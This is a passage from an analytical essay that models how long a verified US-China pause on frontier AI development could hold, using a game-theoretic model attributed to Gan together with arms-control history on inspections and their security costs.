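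The deterrence is weaker than it sounds. A country only just deterred from cheating would still succeed 68% of the time if it tried. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both sides would accept has only a 49% chance of catching a secret advance before it succeeds. An American senator who wanted a 90% chance would need about six times the minimum monitoring, a burden of 5.2 for a gain of 1.5. If each country expects the other to cheat, both still race, so the numbers show only that a pause could hold.

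### Why the window shrinks

While everyone honors a pause, companies keep buying chips to run existing models. A country that starts cheating in the second year therefore has far more compute than if it had started on the first day, and it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level, although the visible gap between them has not changed. The figures below are still based on Gan's six-month doubling of compute.

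| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time in which monitoring must find a cheat | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would do better to abandon the agreement. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the pause no longer holds voluntarily.

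Two changes would make the agreement last longer. The first is for both countries to do the same amount of safety research, with each able to verify the other's. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe during a three-year joint pause is then about a third lower. Applying that reduction to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperating to 2.6, shortens the critical window to 5.44 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5. The second change is to halve the cost of monitoring, which would make the critical window 3.45 months and extend cooperation to month 31.8. That would be enough to secure the 36-month pause in Gan's example to its end, because a country that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

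Plan A's pause would last five years. Gan's equations, extended that far, imply that halving the cost of monitoring would sustain the agreement for about three years, and that adding matched safety research would sustain it for about three and a half. By the end of the fifth year, the window would be little more than a month. For the agreement to last all five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of Gan's baseline, and governments would have to act on the findings within weeks.

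A five-year calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because compute that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, and chip factories and power grids could hardly keep up. The assumed growth rate matters a great deal. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. This also suggests a remedy. In the same equations, if the two countries froze their total stock of AI chips when the pause began, the follower's window would stay at about 15 months for as long as the freeze held, and Gan's clock would stop. A freeze would be a heavy burden, because companies could not expand their use of existing models, and China would have to accept its smaller stock of chips as well as its weaker models. Limiting the growth of the stock, while letting China's grow faster at jointly monitored sites, would be less of a burden and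 still slow the clock.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations, and changing them shifts the dates considerably. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would last only to month 10.8. At 60%, it would end before month three. Terms that leave China expecting to lose the race after the pause would therefore also make it more likely to cheat during the pause.

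Beliefs about danger affect both the value of a pause and whether the leader's threat to restart a race is believable. The game's risks are milder than those in Gan's own simulations, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race, even after catching China cheating, so its threat isn't believable until six months of safety research have made a race safer. The agreement could hold only from about month six to month ten. If a full-speed race by the leader carried a 25% risk instead, the threat would be believable from the start, but a pause would be worth so little that it would fail almost at once.

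The 12-month starting window is probably too long as well. The earlier comparison of chips and diffusion suggested that China would need seven to nine months to catch a paused leader. In Gan's versions, cooperation lasts only to month 2.5 when catching up takes 7.6 months, and to month 8.0 when it takes 9.1 months. Both agreements would last well into the second year if monitoring cost half as much, so whether the real United States and China can begin a pause may depend on cheap monitoring.

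The United States, as the leader, could cheat too, and Gan assumes that the window for detecting this stays fixed at 12 months. If the window shrank as compute grew, and an American breakout became decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation would end at month 12.4 because China would have too little time to react.

Gan also assumes that any discovery of cheating is true, public and followed by an immediate restart. A two-month delay alone would end cooperation at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. The nuclear-test dispute shows that the assumption is optimistic, because American officials made their accusation more than five years after the event and independent seismologists still could not settle it. In an AI pause, a government with evidence of that quality would have to decide within months whether to restart a dangerous race. The two countries could shorten the delay by agreeing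 in advance what evidence would justify a restart and by keeping paused programmes ready to resume, though this would also make cheating quicker.

### The price of being watched

Gan counts the cost of monitoring as money and effort. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections usually cost very little compared with an arms race, and that the main obstacle is what inspectors learn. A state must see enough to know that its rival is not cheating, but not so much that it could use the information to attack or outcompete the rival. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even when both would gain from one.

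Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of the service that guarded Saddam Hussein. He feared that the United States would use the visits to help overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and went to war over weapons that did not exist. If China refused to open a data centre during a pause, American officials could make the same mistake.

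Countries and companies can resist inspections to hide weaknesses as well as strengths. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its army partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. China might resist a full count of its chips because the count would show Washington how well export controls were working. American laboratories might resist because inspectors would discover how easily outsiders could steal their models.

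In Gan's game, the security cost can be added to the price of monitoring. The pause can begin at the baseline price of 27 but not above 47, because the monitoring needed on the first day would then cost more than cooperation is worth. So if the secrets at risk were worth more than about three-quarters of the ordinary cost of monitoring, the two countries would never sign. This calculation understates the problem, because a lost secret also helps the other side and makes it more tempted to break the agreement.

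Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, however, a government's wider ambitions do not matter if monitoring exposes cheating at once and the other side can respond, because the government cannot gain by breaking the agreement. This depends on good monitoring, and monitoring of small AI projects is still poor.

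Governments have found two ways round the problem. One is to limit only what they can see from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s covered large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles were checked by satellite. The other is to limit what inspectors can see. In the 1980s the United States first demanded access anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides settled on inspections that included a sensor at a missile plant, which could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

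A joint AI pause could limit clusters large enough for satellites to find, which both governments could check without trusting each other much. It could also use devices that confirm a site is running existing models and report nothing else. Both approaches are harder than they were with the Soviet Union's missile silos, because China is secretive and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it serves a shopping site or trains a frontier model. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) observes that states want to limit a technology's military use without losing its civilian value, and few technologies mix the two as thoroughly as AI.
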